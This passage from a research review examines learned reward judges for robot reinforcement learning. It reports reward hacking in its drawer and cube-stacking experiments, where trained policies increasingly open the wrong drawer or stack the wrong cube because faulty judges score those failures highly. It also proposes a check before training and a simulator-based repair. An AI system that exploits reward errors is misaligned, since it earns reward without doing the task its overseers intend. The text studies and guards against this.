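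Two judges with the same average error can affect a policy very differently. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts, of which 10 deserve a score of 5 and 90 deserve a 1. One judge gives a 5 to ten attempts that picked up the wrong object and scores everything else correctly. Another gives a 2 to forty failures and makes no other mistakes. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.4. Half of the first judge's 5s go to failures, so the policy may learn whichever behaviour is easier. Under the second judge, every success still scores well above every failure.

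Missed successes do less harm, as Demo2Reward's results suggested, but a judge that misses nearly every success gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

### Learning the right and wrong action together

In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. The expected sign is a fall in the policy's real success rate, but Luo and colleagues found a case where success rose during training, which made the hacking easy to miss.

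They used the simulated cabinet described earlier, where the robot has to open the middle drawer and not the upper one. The starting policy opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and failed by opening the wrong one 14.1% of the time. They trained it with three different uses of the judges and, for comparison, with the simulator's measure of how far the right drawer had opened. Each reward had three to five training runs, and they tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

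| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The 95% intervals extend about three to five points either way. With each of the three learned rewards, the policy got better at the task but also opened the wrong drawer much more often. Robometer ranks attempts more accurately than RoboReward 8B on general tests, yet using it as the reward increased wrong-drawer failures by about as much.

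The problem also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulator-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rewards is 4 to 25 percentage points. These trials covered three separate training runs per reward and provide much stronger evidence than 20 trials could.

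### Why both behaviours become more common

The explanation is that a behaviour does not have to score higher than success to become more common. It only has to score higher than what the policy would otherwise have done. Suppose training maximises the reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$ (here a symbol, not the robot policy of that name). The best policy then produces a rollout $\tau$ with probability

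$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Robometer's mean scores given earlier (0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall) imply about 0.18 for the remaining failures. As a simplification, give every rollout the mean score of its group and set $\beta$ to 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Weight, $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 3.60 | 30% |
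| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.43 | 47% |

After training, about 27% of attempts actually succeeded and about 25% were wrong-drawer failures. Both shares rose as the share of attempts that achieved very little fell. In a related study that began with a different policy, 302 attempts that had achieved very little became successes across five training runs, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

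Stronger optimisation can make the problem worse if wrong-drawer attempts get the highest scores, because they eventually replace successful ones. Luo and colleagues saw the success rate fall this way in both runs of one setting, where a program chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

### A check before training

This explanation leads to a test that requires only the starting policy:

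1. Run the policy once on a set of starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A person can do this from video.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make those failures more common.

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so the test compares its score with the average over all attempts. On a cube-stacking task, the starting policy picked a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaced stacking the right one, and the test compared wrong stacks with successful ones. In one arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and right ones 0.55, and training on Robometer's scores raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other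 arrangements, where the test predicted no problem, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose to 88% and 84%.

The test gave the right prediction in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In a group of drawer experiments, it also predicted harm far better than AUROC, a standard accuracy measure. How far wrong-drawer failures scored above the average had a correlation of 0.80 with how much those failures later increased, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of only 0.10. The main limitation is that someone has to know which wrong behaviour to look for, because a label for opening the wrong drawer will not identify a robot that presses too hard.

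The researchers also repaired the reward in simulation. After each attempt, a program returns every object the instruction does not mention to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer then looks as if nothing happened. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the final policies never stacked the wrong cube.

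Withholding reward whenever another object moves did not work on the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. The repair requires a simulator that can reset and redraw the scene, so it can't correct rewards while a real robot is learning. A policy trained in the simulator with this repair can still run on a real robot.

### Robometer on three new tasks

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested Robometer independently in a setup close to its developers', with π0, DSRL and the same type of robot arm. The tasks were taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup into a box, and stacking cups. The study compared the original Robometer with versions adapted with LoRA on a few failed attempts. Each policy had 20 trials in random order, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running.

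Policies trained with the original Robometer removed the lid in 80% of trials, poured successfully in 35% and stacked the cups in 5%. π0 had stacked the cups in 45% of trials before this training, so learning from Robometer made it much worse at that task. The drop from nine successes to one is too large to be chance variation between trials, although another training run might have given a different result. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything.

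In these experiments a person supplied the success label and Robometer supplied only the progress score, so a false success verdict can't have caused this. The correct signal at the end of the episode did not make up for misleading rewards along the way. Potential-based shaping, as in VLM-PBRS, is designed to avoid this problem.

Adapting Robometer with recorded failures improved policies' success rates. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues collected the failures in four ways. They guided the arm by hand, ran π0, filmed a person doing the task badly, and altered a successful attempt in a simulated copy of the scene. They used five recordings per task for the hand-guided failures and ten for each of the others. Averaged over the three tasks, policies succeeded 60% to 73% of the time with the adapted versions and 40% with the original. With 60 trials per version, even the smallest gain has an interval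 that narrowly excludes zero, at 2 to 38 points. The differences among the four sources could be due to chance, so the ones that take less effort to collect seem worth trying first.

More data sometimes made the judge worse. With ten π0 rollouts per task, Robometer ranked held-out attempts about as well as it did with five hand-guided failures. With twenty rollouts, it did worse than with no adaptation. Training also ran longer with more data, so the cause could be overtraining rather than the recordings themselves.

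### Why accuracy predicts success in some studies and not others

The same study measured how well its judges ranked 250 recorded attempts by two other policies, and compared this with the robot results. Over 15 combinations of judge and task, policy success correlated at 0.40 with Kendall's tau and at 0.24 with the AUROC for detecting success. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The 95% interval for the larger one, about −0.14 to 0.76, excludes the 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found.

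Pouring shows that a policy can improve even when the reward model's judgement of a recorded attempt barely does. In one failed attempt that deserved a score of 0.4, the original Robometer's score rose to 0.77 because the cup was moving. The version adapted with simulated failures made nearly the same mistake, while the version adapted with hand-guided failures ended close to the right score. Yet the policy trained with the simulated-failure version succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the original. One example may not be typical, but it suggests that the recorded attempts did not test whatever had improved.

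Part of the disagreement between the studies may come from how different the judges were. Lee and colleagues compared an untuned model with increasingly well-trained ones, while Thiruvenkadam and colleagues mostly compared small adaptations of one good judge. Suppose accuracy explains 69% of the variation in success and everything else explains 31%. If the judges differed only a third as much in accuracy, the variation due to accuracy would shrink by a factor of nine, and the correlation would be

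$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69/9}{0.69/9+0.31}} \approx 0.44$$

That is close to the 0.40 in the robot study, even though accuracy matters just as much as before. Combining three tasks of different difficulty could lower the correlation further. The original Robometer on stacking cups was the only judge in the robot study that did badly on both offline measures, and it was also the one that ruined the policy. Offline tests may therefore be good at ruling out a very bad judge but poor at choosing between two reasonable ones.

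How the policy learns may also matter. *Grana* (2026) used several judges to score the same stored rollouts and trained policies on them without further practice. Policies trained with its own judge had 65.0% success at inserting a star-shaped piece and 66.7% at moving tubes from a box to a rack, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for the best other judge on each task. Among four of the judges, those with lower error on 50 held-out tasks led to equal or higher success on both robot tasks. *Dream2Reward* (2026) ran a similar comparison on four real tasks, with 100 stored recordings and 50 trials for each, and its judge led to the highest success rate on all four.

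In both papers, the developers' own judge won. A judge's accuracy may also be a better guide to policy performance when the data are fixed, as in VITA's policy experiment, because the policy can't find through practice behaviour that the judge scores wrongly. For a policy that does practise, it makes sense to test the judge on the policy's own attempts and to repeat the test as the policy changes.
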